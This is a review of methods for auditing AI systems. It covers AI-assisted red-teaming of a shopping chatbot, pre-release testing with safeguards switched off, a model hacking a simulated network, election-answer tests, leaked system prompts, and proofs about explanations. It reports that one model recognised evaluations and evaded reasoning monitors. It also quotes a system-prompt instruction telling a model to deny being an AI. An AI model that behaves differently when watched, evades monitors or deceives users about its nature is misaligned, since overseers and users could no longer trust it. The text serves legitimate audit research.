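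The researchers built a shopping assistant for users to audit. An auditor could choose a type of shopper, a product and a kind of failure to look for, such as unsafe advice, invented facts or disregard for a budget. The AI then suggested messages to send. In one, a shopper asked which supplements her mother could take to control her blood sugar because she could not afford her medicine. Auditors could also send two requests that differed only in a stated characteristic of the shopper, such as sex, and compare the recommendations. This adapts the paired-tester method of housing audits to a chatbot.

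Each of the 71 auditors worked both with and without the AI's help, so differences between people cannot explain the results. On average, auditors made the assistant fail in 4.0 per cent of attempts without help and 14.2 per cent with it. They also tried a wider range of approaches when they had help.

The AI's suggestions introduced auditors to new approaches but could also narrow what they tried afterwards. Auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. Formally, a person made every final judgment about what counted as a failure, but some of those judgments may have done little more than approve the AI's assessment. If the count of successful attempts depended on assessments that people accepted without much thought, part of the increase in that count could reflect the AI's assessments rather than additional failures.

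The helper models and the shopping assistant also ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Park and colleagues warn that automated testers can share the blind spots of the models they test, and their own design is open to this objection. The helper may miss a false claim about a product for the same reason the assistant made it. Using a helper from a different company would be an easy way to find out how much this matters.

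Another concern is the auditors' own experience, which is the main reason for involving ordinary users. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, people found biases because they were plus-size, Indian or in a lesbian relationship. An auditor who plays an invented shopper and sends a message the AI has written draws on much less of that experience. The higher success rate shows that people found more failures of the kinds the researchers had listed, but not that they found more failures that only users would recognize.

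Four responsible AI practitioners then examined the combined results. In addition to a list of failures, they wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered. They also wanted the full sequence of messages behind each failure, so that they could test whether the same attack still worked after a fix. Finally, they wanted evidence that the helper models were reliable, since a company that used them would have to evaluate two AI systems instead of one.

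The researchers' dashboard partly meets the first demand by showing unsuccessful attempts alongside successful ones. If auditors find five unsafe answers in 10 questions about medicines and five in 200 about toys, the failure rates are 50 and 2.5 per cent, but a report that lists only the failures makes the two problems look equally serious. People who test a system unaided, as Twitter users did, can leave out the attempts that found nothing. A tool can record these automatically, which may be its most useful contribution to a user audit.

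### Applying the results to real audits

These studies show that small groups of ordinary people can find real problems when researchers give them time, instructions and a suitable tool. It is much less certain that a large, unpaid group would do as well. DeVos and colleagues paid participants $20 for the interview, $25 for the workshop and up to $30 for their diary reports. Most people in the audit of Twitter's cropping contributed a single post, and people who spend a minute on an audit are unlikely to spend half an hour using IndieLabel.

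Small samples also limit what an audit can find. Suppose only 1 per cent of users have the experience needed to recognize a certain harm. A random group of 17 has a 16 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 71 has a chance of about 51 per cent. Recruiting from the affected community would be more effective than increasing the sample, but the organizers would have to suspect beforehand which community that was. A spontaneous audit avoids this problem because the people who notice the harm start the audit.

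Researchers' instructions may matter as much as their tools. DeVos and colleagues told participants that the study concerned harmful bias and began with searches they expected to produce it. They acknowledge that their examples may have led participants to focus on stereotypes. People who expect to find bias will also report some that isn't there, and none of these experiments establishes how often. Researchers could measure this by including systems, or parts of systems, that they have already tested and found fair, and counting the reports of bias in them.

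*Beyond Bias Detection* studied community members as auditors of public algorithms. It found that they reasoned from consistent values and adjusted their judgments to the circumstances, but did not always give priority to the biases they recognized. A company or agency that counts how many people report a problem may therefore misjudge how much those people want it fixed.

The claim that users find what experts miss has the weakest evidence. Lam and colleagues compared their participants' findings with audits that experts had published earlier, using other methods and perhaps with other aims. Experts who had spent half an hour with IndieLabel might have found the same veiled hate. In a fair comparison, experts and users would test the same system with the same tool for the same amount of time, and judges would decide which problems are real, serious and new without knowing who reported them.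 The experts would need to include people from the communities concerned, since an auditor can have both technical training and relevant experience.

Lam expects that IndieLabel's method could easily be adapted to other systems, such as a company's software for rating job applicants, but this seems optimistic because the method needs a large set of cases that many people have already rated individually and that an auditor may look at. Such sets exist for internet comments but generally not for job applications, which are private and often receive no rating other than a recruiter's decision. An employer could supply anonymized applications and pay people to rate them, but rejected applicants could not build such a tool without the employer's help.

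## Chatbots: expert testing before release and records of everyday use

A chatbot built on a general-purpose model has many more uses than the comment classifier that IndieLabel's participants audited. It may correct a student's code in one conversation and discuss someone's illness in the next. Outside experts test some of these models before release, with access the public never gets. Users, however, know what they wanted from a conversation and whether they think they got it.

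### What outside testers can examine before release

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block requests or answers. When a chatbot refuses, the public cannot tell which safeguard was responsible or what the model could have done without it. If the developer gives outside testers versions with safeguards switched off, they can find out.

OpenAI let SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, test its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions of the model with three combinations of safeguards against biological misuse.

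| Trained refusals | Separate filters | What a test of this version can show |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | How the public product would respond |
| On | Off | Whether the model refuses without help from filters |
| Off | Off | What the model is able to do |

SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with every safeguard on had always refused these requests, so users could not have discovered the weakness, but it would have mattered if someone had bypassed the filters.

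The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tested whether the same model could break into a computer network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had a pre-release version from November 10 to 13. The model broke into a simulated company network without human help on all 12 runs, half of which took more than 15 hours. A model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would succeed on all 12 less than one time in 20.

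The test conditions favoured the model. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows the model's capability, but not what a customer could do to a real company with the public version. An older OpenAI model failed every attempt, so if it had the same head start, the error alone cannot explain the newer model's success.

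AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's classification of the model's cyber capability as "Critical". AISI therefore judged the model against a threshold that OpenAI itself had written.

Outside testers also examine how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In September, OpenAI published test results for the previous version in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card includes outside evaluations by AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research of the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developer intends. A developer can also share internal documents, such as its own test results, which Casper and colleagues count as "outside-the-box" access.

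### Whether developers must give access

In the United States, this access was officially voluntary in late 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The weeks-long withdrawal gave other companies a strong reason to volunteer. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

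The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. It does not generally require developers to let a government body test the models before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to independent outside testing, with some exceptions.

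### What these tests can miss

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations and adapt to each user, but testers usually start with a blank account. In the position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that audits should examine how a chatbot interacts with a particular person over time and what that person experiences as harmful.

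Cha criticises three assumptions behind many audits: that testers can define harm without observing real use, that members of a demographic group agree on what is harmful, and that their views stay the same. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending dishes from a user's culture. She may enjoy this at first and later find it reductive, while another user from the same background may never mind. An auditor who checks replies against a fixed list of harms would record no harm for either user.

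The argument applies best to ambiguous cases like this one. Cha leaves out slurs and open stereotypes, about which people broadly agree. The argument also doesn't apply to clear factual errors, such as an incorrect voting deadline, because they are wrong regardless of who reads them.

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a harmful reply. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time, independently of what came before, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one. The risk may be higher if one bad reply makes the next more likely. Developers test for some of this. The GPT-6 Astra card covers attempts to defeat the safeguards over several turns, mental-health conversations with simulated users, and false answers in cases that real users had flagged. But simulated users lack the months of history that a real person may have with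 a chatbot.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had acknowledged in September that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

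Suppose a model acts improperly in 4 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2.5 per cent. They cannot correct this figure unless they know how often the model recognised a test and how much that changed its behaviour. This problem weakens evidence of good behaviour the most. AISI's finding is more reliable, because the model did break into the network, whether or not it recognised the test.

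### Students' records of their own conversations

Records of everyday use avoid some of these difficulties. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for reporting on conversations with ChatGPT. Users state what the conversation was for and how it went, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and paste a link that lets the researchers retrieve the full transcript. Because people decide to report a conversation only after having it, the conversation contains no form or test question for the model to detect.

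The researchers tried the extension for two weeks with 26 students at a university in the northeastern United States. Students could enter a raffle for six $50 gift cards, and the researchers encouraged them to report at least one conversation a day. The students sent 206 reports, of which 194 had usable transcripts. Two researchers read each transcript alongside the student's comments and counted a failure only if the student indicated that the conversation had not met their goal.

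The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194 conversations (23 per cent) were failures. The model misunderstood the request in 15 of these, repeated attempts failed in 10, and the model stated something false in 7. One student rated a conversation 4 despite asking 16 follow-up questions and noting that about 10 per cent of what the model said was inaccurate, so a company that saw only the rating would have counted the conversation as a success.

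Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty rather than engagement. This is too strong as a general rule, since 70 per cent of conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure. The comparison also does not show that length causes failure, because people ask again when the first answer is bad. The type of task may explain part of the gap, because students' coding conversations had more follow-ups than average and failed more often.

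The failure rate does not apply to all student conversations, because the researchers asked for conversations worth reflecting on. They suggest also collecting a random sample, with users' permission, to measure the difference. They acknowledge that they chose the questions and categories themselves, although they want communities to do this. In Hacohen's terms, the pilot was a user-assisted audit rather than a user-driven one.

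More basically, people can report only the failures they notice. A student who believes an invented citation may rate the conversation a 5. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat their count of seven factual errors as a minimum.

### Instructions that users cannot see

A company that builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. People who test the model before release cannot know what instructions every company will later give it, and users rarely see those instructions.

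Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, using public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. To check that the texts were genuine, they asked the collections' maintainers how the prompts had been gathered and compared copies of the same prompt from different sources. For each of eight subjects, including honesty, privacy and manipulation, they then labelled each relevant instruction as protecting users or working against them.

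An AI model proposed the labels, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts labelled an instruction as problematic only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation. The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, but the results section gives 1,818 distinct passages, some of which received labels on several subjects.

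All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but 34 of the 88 (39 per cent) also had at least one that worked against users. One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another directed the model to work users' personal information into its answers without explaining that it had access to that information. A user might detect the first instruction by asking the chatbot directly whether it is an AI, but the second would be very hard to detect from the answers alone, so access to the instructions is valuable.

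The experts set aside 29 passages as borderline, such as an instruction that the chatbot never suggest ending a conversation. A lonely user may welcome such a chatbot but still be worse off for using it.

Lin and colleagues report that prompts became more protective between 2024 and 2025, with the average number of protective instructions rising from 15.0 to 38.4. But the average prompt also grew from about 9,000 to more than 30,000 characters, so the number per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3. Longer prompts cover more situations, which may help users, but the number of instructions partly reflects prompt length.

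The ranking of companies also needs caution, because Anthropic, which came first with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product, developed Claude, the model that proposed the labels. Claude may have been better at recognising protections written in its developer's style, though the human reviewers could correct this.

The completed audit examined documents, so it does not establish how the products behaved. A model may not follow a harmful instruction, or may protect users without being told to. Experts set the standard and made the judgments, so this was not a user audit, even though it focused on users' interests. Lin and colleagues also propose that developers confidentially submit system prompts to independent auditors before release and receive a public certificate if they pass. This would give auditors current prompts instead of leaked ones, but a company could change its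 prompt the day after certification unless the scheme required another review.

### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Testers can find some failures more easily by asking questions with known answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The tests produced 151,872 answers about 63 close races. To approximate what voters ask, the testers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions.

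*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across questions on all subjects, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites an earlier study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, but counting incomplete answers naturally produces a higher figure.

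Error rates varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the average error rate for the other four was about 7 per cent. The announcement does not give the number of answers per product, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error for each.

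Results also differed by language. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Refusals leave Spanish speakers with less help, though a refusal is less dangerous than a wrong deadline.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This is a reasonable objection to using the figures to estimate what voters saw, because the consumer product can include instructions and protections that the developer interface leaves out. The testers replied that they got comparable results on the web version. If so, missing safeguards do not explain Claude's high error rate.

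The strength of that reply depends on how many questions they repeated. With 100 questions on each interface, a gap between 33 wrong answers on one and 23 on the other could easily arise by chance. Asking several hundred identical questions through both on the same day would settle the matter, and Anthropic could do this as easily as its critics. Even if the web version proved more accurate, the original result would still apply to voters who use other companies' products built through the developer interface.

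Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the test may have led to a change. The testers had an interest in the work, since Gardner founded the non-profit and a Dewey Digital executive said the data would help people prepare "AI strategies". The questions based on political attacks covered only attacks on Democratic candidates. A wrong deadline is still an error, though, and anyone can check such an answer against an official website.

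The election test found errors that MonitrLLM might have missed, because a voter who receives a false deadline, stated confidently, has no reason to report it until it is too late to vote.

### Where to report a flaw

SecureBio could report a weakness directly to the developer and test the corrected version. Most people who find a flaw have no such arrangement and may not know which company to tell. Suppose a student notices that a homework app gives dangerous advice about mixing chemicals. The app's maker can add a warning to its system prompt, but if the fault lies in a model that 50 other apps use, those apps will still have the fault. Other developers' models may also have it.

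*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws, modelled on how researchers report software vulnerabilities. A standard form would help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only security problems, and would promise not to take legal action against people who had followed agreed rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

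WeAudit helps users write better reports, and this proposal concerns what happens to those reports afterwards. It would make it harder for a company to deny knowing about a problem, and would reduce the legal risk that ended AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram. But it could also attract thousands of vague or duplicate complaints, and somebody would have to pay staff to sort them. Companies might need time to fix a dangerous flaw before its details became public.

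### The privacy cost of sharing conversations

A full transcript makes a report much more useful because a developer can see what led to the failure, but it may also contain a user's medical history or a friend's secrets. MonitrLLM gives each participant a random identifier instead of an account, and lets people view and delete their reports. But a random identifier does not anonymise a conversation in which somebody describes their job, town and family. The links also make a conversation available outside ChatGPT, and the researchers lost some transcripts because participants had deactivated the links.

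Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit sensitive conversations. This was sensible, but fewer than 2 per cent of the conversations they collected concerned health or creative hobbies. A study with this rule will provide little evidence of how a chatbot responds to someone who is ill or in distress, when a failure could do the most damage.

Cha warns that the burden would also be uneven. If a chatbot relies on users' corrections to learn what harms them, the people it misunderstands most often must correct it more and reveal more about themselves to do so. Members of minority groups could end up doing the most work and giving up the most privacy for a product that others find satisfactory from the start.

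Users can report some flaws without sharing anything personal. Somebody who receives a wrong voting deadline can ask the same question in a new conversation and report that one instead. This doesn't work when the failure depends on months of earlier conversations, because removing the history may also remove the failure. Testers with blank accounts miss these failures too, so auditors most need users' records for the failures that require users to share the most personal information.

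## Explanations as audit evidence: proofs and experiments

A transcript shows what a chatbot told someone, but not why. An explanation can give the reason, and the law sometimes requires one, as the Uber drivers' cases showed. Before an auditor can rely on an explanation, someone has to establish that it describes the system accurately and that readers draw the right conclusions from it. Computer scientists have used proofs to work out when an auditor could catch a false explanation, and experiments to find out what people learn from explanations.

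### Three types of explanation

A hypothetical lender scores loan applicants by doubling their savings, in thousands of pounds, and adding their years in their current job. It lends to anyone who scores at least 7. Maya has savings of £1,000 and has been in her job for one year, so she scores 3 and the lender refuses her. The lender could truthfully explain the refusal in at least three ways.

| Type of explanation | What the lender could tell Maya |
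|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | You would have got the loan with £2,600 in savings and 1.8 years in your job. |
| Feature attribution | Compared with someone who has £2,000 and four years in a job, you lost 2 points for savings and 3 for time in your job. |
| Anchor, a rule-like explanation | We refuse everyone who has less than £2,000 in savings and less than three years in their job. |

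The counterfactual explanation describes the nearest case the lender would approve, since 2 × 2.6 + 1.8 = 7. "Nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance on a chart where £1,000 and one year are the same length.

Feature attributions are among the most common explanations of AI decisions, according to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the result. For a simple score like the lender's, the contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a baseline. Barach (2026) uses this formula to explain job applicants' scores in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The contributions depend heavily on the baseline. If the lender compared Maya with someone who had £4,000 in savings and one year in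 a job, she would have lost 6 points for savings and none for time in her job. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from that zero that the lender ignores time in a job.

An anchor is a set of conditions under which the decision stays the same. Its precision is the share of people meeting the conditions who get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all applicants who meet the conditions. Maya's anchor has a precision of 100 per cent. It is easy to understand, but she can't tell from it that £1,000 of savings counts twice as much as a year in her job.

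### How much one truthful explanation can reveal

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how explanations could help an auditor answer the narrow question of whether a given feature affects decisions. It does if two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different decisions. Housing auditors ask much the same question when they send matched testers to a landlord.

They treat the audit as a game. The company keeps its model secret. The auditor submits a made-up input, and the company returns a decision and an explanation of an agreed type. The auditor then submits another input or stops and answers yes or no. If the feature changes the decision in more than a chosen share of pairs, ε, the auditor must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If the feature never changes a decision, the auditor must always answer no. They assume that the company tells the truth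 and that the auditor knows what kind of model it uses.

An auditor without explanations can test random pairs. If the feature changes the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, the auditor must test about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one where it does.

With a nearest counterfactual, one query is enough for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. On a chart of savings against years, the boundary between refusal and approval is a straight line. The shortest route from a point to a straight line meets it at a right angle, and for a linear model this is the direction in which the features change in proportion to their weights. The nearest counterfactual is therefore

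x′ = x + t·w,

where x is the original input, w is the list of weights, and t is the missing score divided by the sum of the squared weights. Maya is 4 points short, so t = 4 / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. Her savings must rise by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and her years by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which takes her from (1, 1) to (2.6, 1.8).

The auditor does this calculation in reverse. The difference between the two points is (1.6, 0.8), so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The auditor cannot tell from the explanation whether the lender uses weights of 2 and 1 with a threshold of 7, or 20 and 10 with a threshold of 70, but both produce the same decisions. If the application form also asked for a neighbourhood rating, any change to the rating in the nearest counterfactual would show that the lender uses it, and no change would mean its weight is zero.

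The table compares how the number of queries grows in the worst case. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show that doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of queries in some cases, but not exactly how many an auditor would need.

| Model | Explanation | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None (random pairs) | (1/ε) × log(1/δ) |
| Linear, with d features | None | d × log(1/ε) |
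| Linear, with d features | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear, with d features | Least helpful anchors | About the same as with none |
| Decision tree | Path to the decision | Number of nodes in the tree |

Anchors may not help an auditor, because a company can give a true one that adds no information. If a linear model's threshold is zero, multiplying all of an applicant's values by the same positive number never changes the decision. An anchor that covers only such multiples therefore gives the auditor no information beyond the decision itself. More typical anchors helped in an experiment with American census data, where Yadav and colleagues estimated a model's weights more accurately with less than half the queries.

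A decision tree checks an input against a series of conditions, and its explanation lists the conditions that led to the decision. The auditor submits inputs until the feature appears in one of these lists. This could take as many queries as there are nodes, but usually takes far fewer. For a tree with 1,158 nodes trained on the census data, the auditor needed 10 queries on average to find that it used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit default, the averages were 54 queries with explanations and 905 with random testing.

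The one-query result is harder to apply to the explanations people receive. A lender might tell Maya only that she needed £3,000 in savings, which is true and easier to follow. But that explanation leaves her years in the job unchanged even though they affect the decision, so an auditor couldn't assume that an unchanged feature was unused. The units also matter. If the lender measured savings in single pounds, the nearest counterfactual would be four more years in her job and less than a penny in extra savings. The exact figures would still reveal the weights, but if the lender rounded to the nearest pound, it would appear to ignore savings.

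The proof also assumes that every feature can take any numerical value, but most forms record sex as one of a few fixed categories. If the model gives sex a small weight, the nearest counterfactual may leave it unchanged because switching it would be too large a step. The result is therefore least secure for some of the characteristics that discrimination law protects.

In a more complex model, the decision boundary can also bend. Suppose a lender considers postcode only for people who have spent less than two years in their job. For someone with ten years in their job, the nearest counterfactual may be accurate and still not include postcode.

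Even a correct "no" would not clear the lender of discrimination, because a model that ignores sex can rely on information closely related to it, as the Apple Card's critics argued. Barach's results illustrate this. The method replaces an applicant's protected characteristics with those of the favoured group, scores the application again and flags any decision that changes. Reviewing 5 per cent of decisions in the census data found 55 per cent of the people the method counts as harmed, but the same test defines who was harmed, so this mostly shows that the method ranks its own findings well. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the impact ratio rose but groups still fared differently, because supposedly neutral features were correlated with the protected ones.

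A company may also object that a single exact counterfactual reveals its scoring rule. Yadav and colleagues consider this concern legitimate and suggest cryptographic proofs, which could let a company demonstrate a fact about its model without disclosing the model.

### When the company might lie

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, drop the assumption that the company is truthful. They compare it to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race but tells them it is because of their shoes. A guest in white shoes can confirm that she is wearing them and that he refused her, but not that he refuses everyone in white shoes.

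For any single decision, some lawful rule would have produced the same result, so an explanation citing such a rule fits everything the person knows, whether or not the company used that rule. The proof holds even if every explanation is clear, refers correctly to the person's details and agrees with the decision they got. A company that controls both its decisions and its explanations can therefore mislead people without any one of them being able to tell.

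Several users together have a better chance of detecting a false explanation than one user alone. If a bouncer refuses one person for wearing white shoes but admits another who is wearing them, the shoes were not a sufficient reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan look for two people who get different decisions despite being identical in every characteristic the system may lawfully use. They prove that a system which uses a forbidden characteristic always has at least one such pair and that a lawful system has none. In the worst case, though, users would have to try every possible input to find a pair.

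To see how hard the search might be, the researchers trained neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They then replaced the four features they had labelled discriminatory, which included age and being a foreigner, with those of other customers. Replacing all four at once changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of cases, while replacing sex and status alone changed it in 0.27 per cent. They report that users would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to find a contradiction with 99 per cent confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent. For 99 per cent, about 107 to 1,704 pairs would be enough. This is still far too many for one borrower, and a lender could limit how many applications it answers. An organised group with permission to submit test applications could manage it.

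These tests compare only inputs and decisions, so they do not use the explanations. An explanation helps by committing the company to a general rule that other people's results can contradict. If the lender tells Maya that it refuses everyone with less than £2,000 in savings, and Tom got a loan with £1,500, the rule is false. Tom can differ from Maya in every other way, so users don't need to find her exact double. This works only if the lender states a complete rule, because a vague reason such as "Your savings were low" is almost impossible to disprove. The rule must also have been meant to apply at the time of both decisions.

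### Checking an explanation against other people's decisions

The chance of finding someone like Tom depends on how many people the explanation covers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) centres on this relationship. The auditor in the paper, who could be a regulator or a group of users, does not trust the company. The auditor gets a random sample of people's data, decisions and explanations, and cannot choose whom to include.

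In this framework, an explanation consists of a region (the set of cases it applies to) and a simple rule that predicts the decision there. Its error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule's prediction is wrong. The auditor sets a tolerable error and tries to estimate how many of the company's explanations exceed it.

To measure an explanation's error, the auditor needs records of other people in the region the explanation covers. If the region covers 1 per cent of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. If it covers one applicant in a million, the same sample has about a one in a thousand chance of containing any. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in general, no method of combining sparse evidence avoids this problem. The number of records needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the coverage of the narrowest explanation. With too few records,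 for any auditor there is some combination of model and explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

Explanations tend to cover a smaller share of cases as models use more features, because fewer people resemble each other in all of them. The proof uses an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives points on the middle sphere the opposite decision to the rest. With d features, an explanation that draws a straight boundary near a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers no more than one case in 3^(d−1). That limit is one in 59,049 with 11 features and about one in 3.5 billion with 21. Real data need not be arranged this way, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a similar problem with images.

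They conclude that in the high-dimensional settings typical of modern machine learning, groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". This would be too strong as a general claim about user audits. They also prove that auditing works when explanations cover enough people, and acknowledge that anchors for tables with few features can meet this condition. Their framework excludes SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, because its explanations do not specify a region. Users also may not need to estimate how many explanations are wrong, since one well-documented contradiction can be enough to support a complaint.

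An auditor who can choose the inputs could check Maya's anchor without waiting for suitable applicants, by making up applications that meet its conditions and counting how many the lender refuses. By a standard formula that Yadav and colleagues use, 185 queries are enough to measure the anchor's precision to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. But if a feature changes the decision in a tenth of all pairs, testing 29 random pairs would probably reveal this without any explanation. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who suspect a company of lying to test random pairs rather than rely on anchors and verify them.

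Part of a counterfactual is easier to check. The auditor can submit an application with £2,600 and 1.8 years and see whether the lender approves it. It is harder to establish that no nearer application would succeed, because the auditor has to search the applications in between. If the lender uses one model to answer the auditor and another for customers, no number of queries will expose this. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead. An auditor with full decision records could also compare the answers with the decisions real applicants received.

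### What people learn from explanations

Maya could receive a true explanation and still misunderstand it. In an experiment with 200 people, Baer and colleagues tested how the accuracy of explanations affects understanding. A simulated AI sorted line charts into two classes, depending on whether a particular stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The explanation highlighted the stretch that had supposedly determined the class. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. The charts had no meaning outside the experiment, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

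| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so an explanation that was 70 per cent correct was almost useless. The researchers could not tell whether people did worse with explanations that were 85 per cent correct than with perfect ones. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used.

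Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. An auditor who asks users whether an explanation was helpful will therefore get the least informative answers when the explanation is wrong. Companies' technical measures may not solve this problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard quality measures for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings on three datasets and found that they were generally only weakly related.

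In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate information could make people overlook discrimination. They built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy of 93.7 per cent is lower than the 94.8 per cent it would achieve by predicting that everyone will pass, though the figure sounds impressive on its own.

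The 83 participants reviewed eight graduates each. The first group saw only basic information about the model, the graduate's profile and the prediction. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw those statistics along with charts of the graduate's characteristics and details of similar graduates. All of this was true, but none of it revealed how the model worked. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two. They also trusted the model more than the first group did, and were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups.

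In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody fully identified the rule. The experiment shows that people can feel better informed while becoming less likely to notice discrimination. It is not evidence against explanations that reveal bias, because the researchers chose the additional material for its irrelevance.

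### Explanations designed to reveal bias

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people who worked in human resources and 35 job seekers a dashboard meant to help them spot bias. It showed how software that suggests job vacancies treated different groups, using four measures of fairness that included the impact ratio. The researchers had generated the data and built in biases concerning age, gender and language.

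Participants had to choose a characteristic and name the most disadvantaged group. Of the 70, 42 answered correctly, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming "gender" when they should have named women or men. The human resources staff did no better than the job seekers. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but those who understood the measures better were not, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups prominently. The study had no comparison group without the dashboard, so it does not establish how much the dashboard helped.

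People's confidence that they understood the dashboard was only weakly correlated with their scores on a test of it (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Their confidence was more strongly correlated with prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). Such measures are easy to misread. The study's own discussion describes a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, when a low one is.

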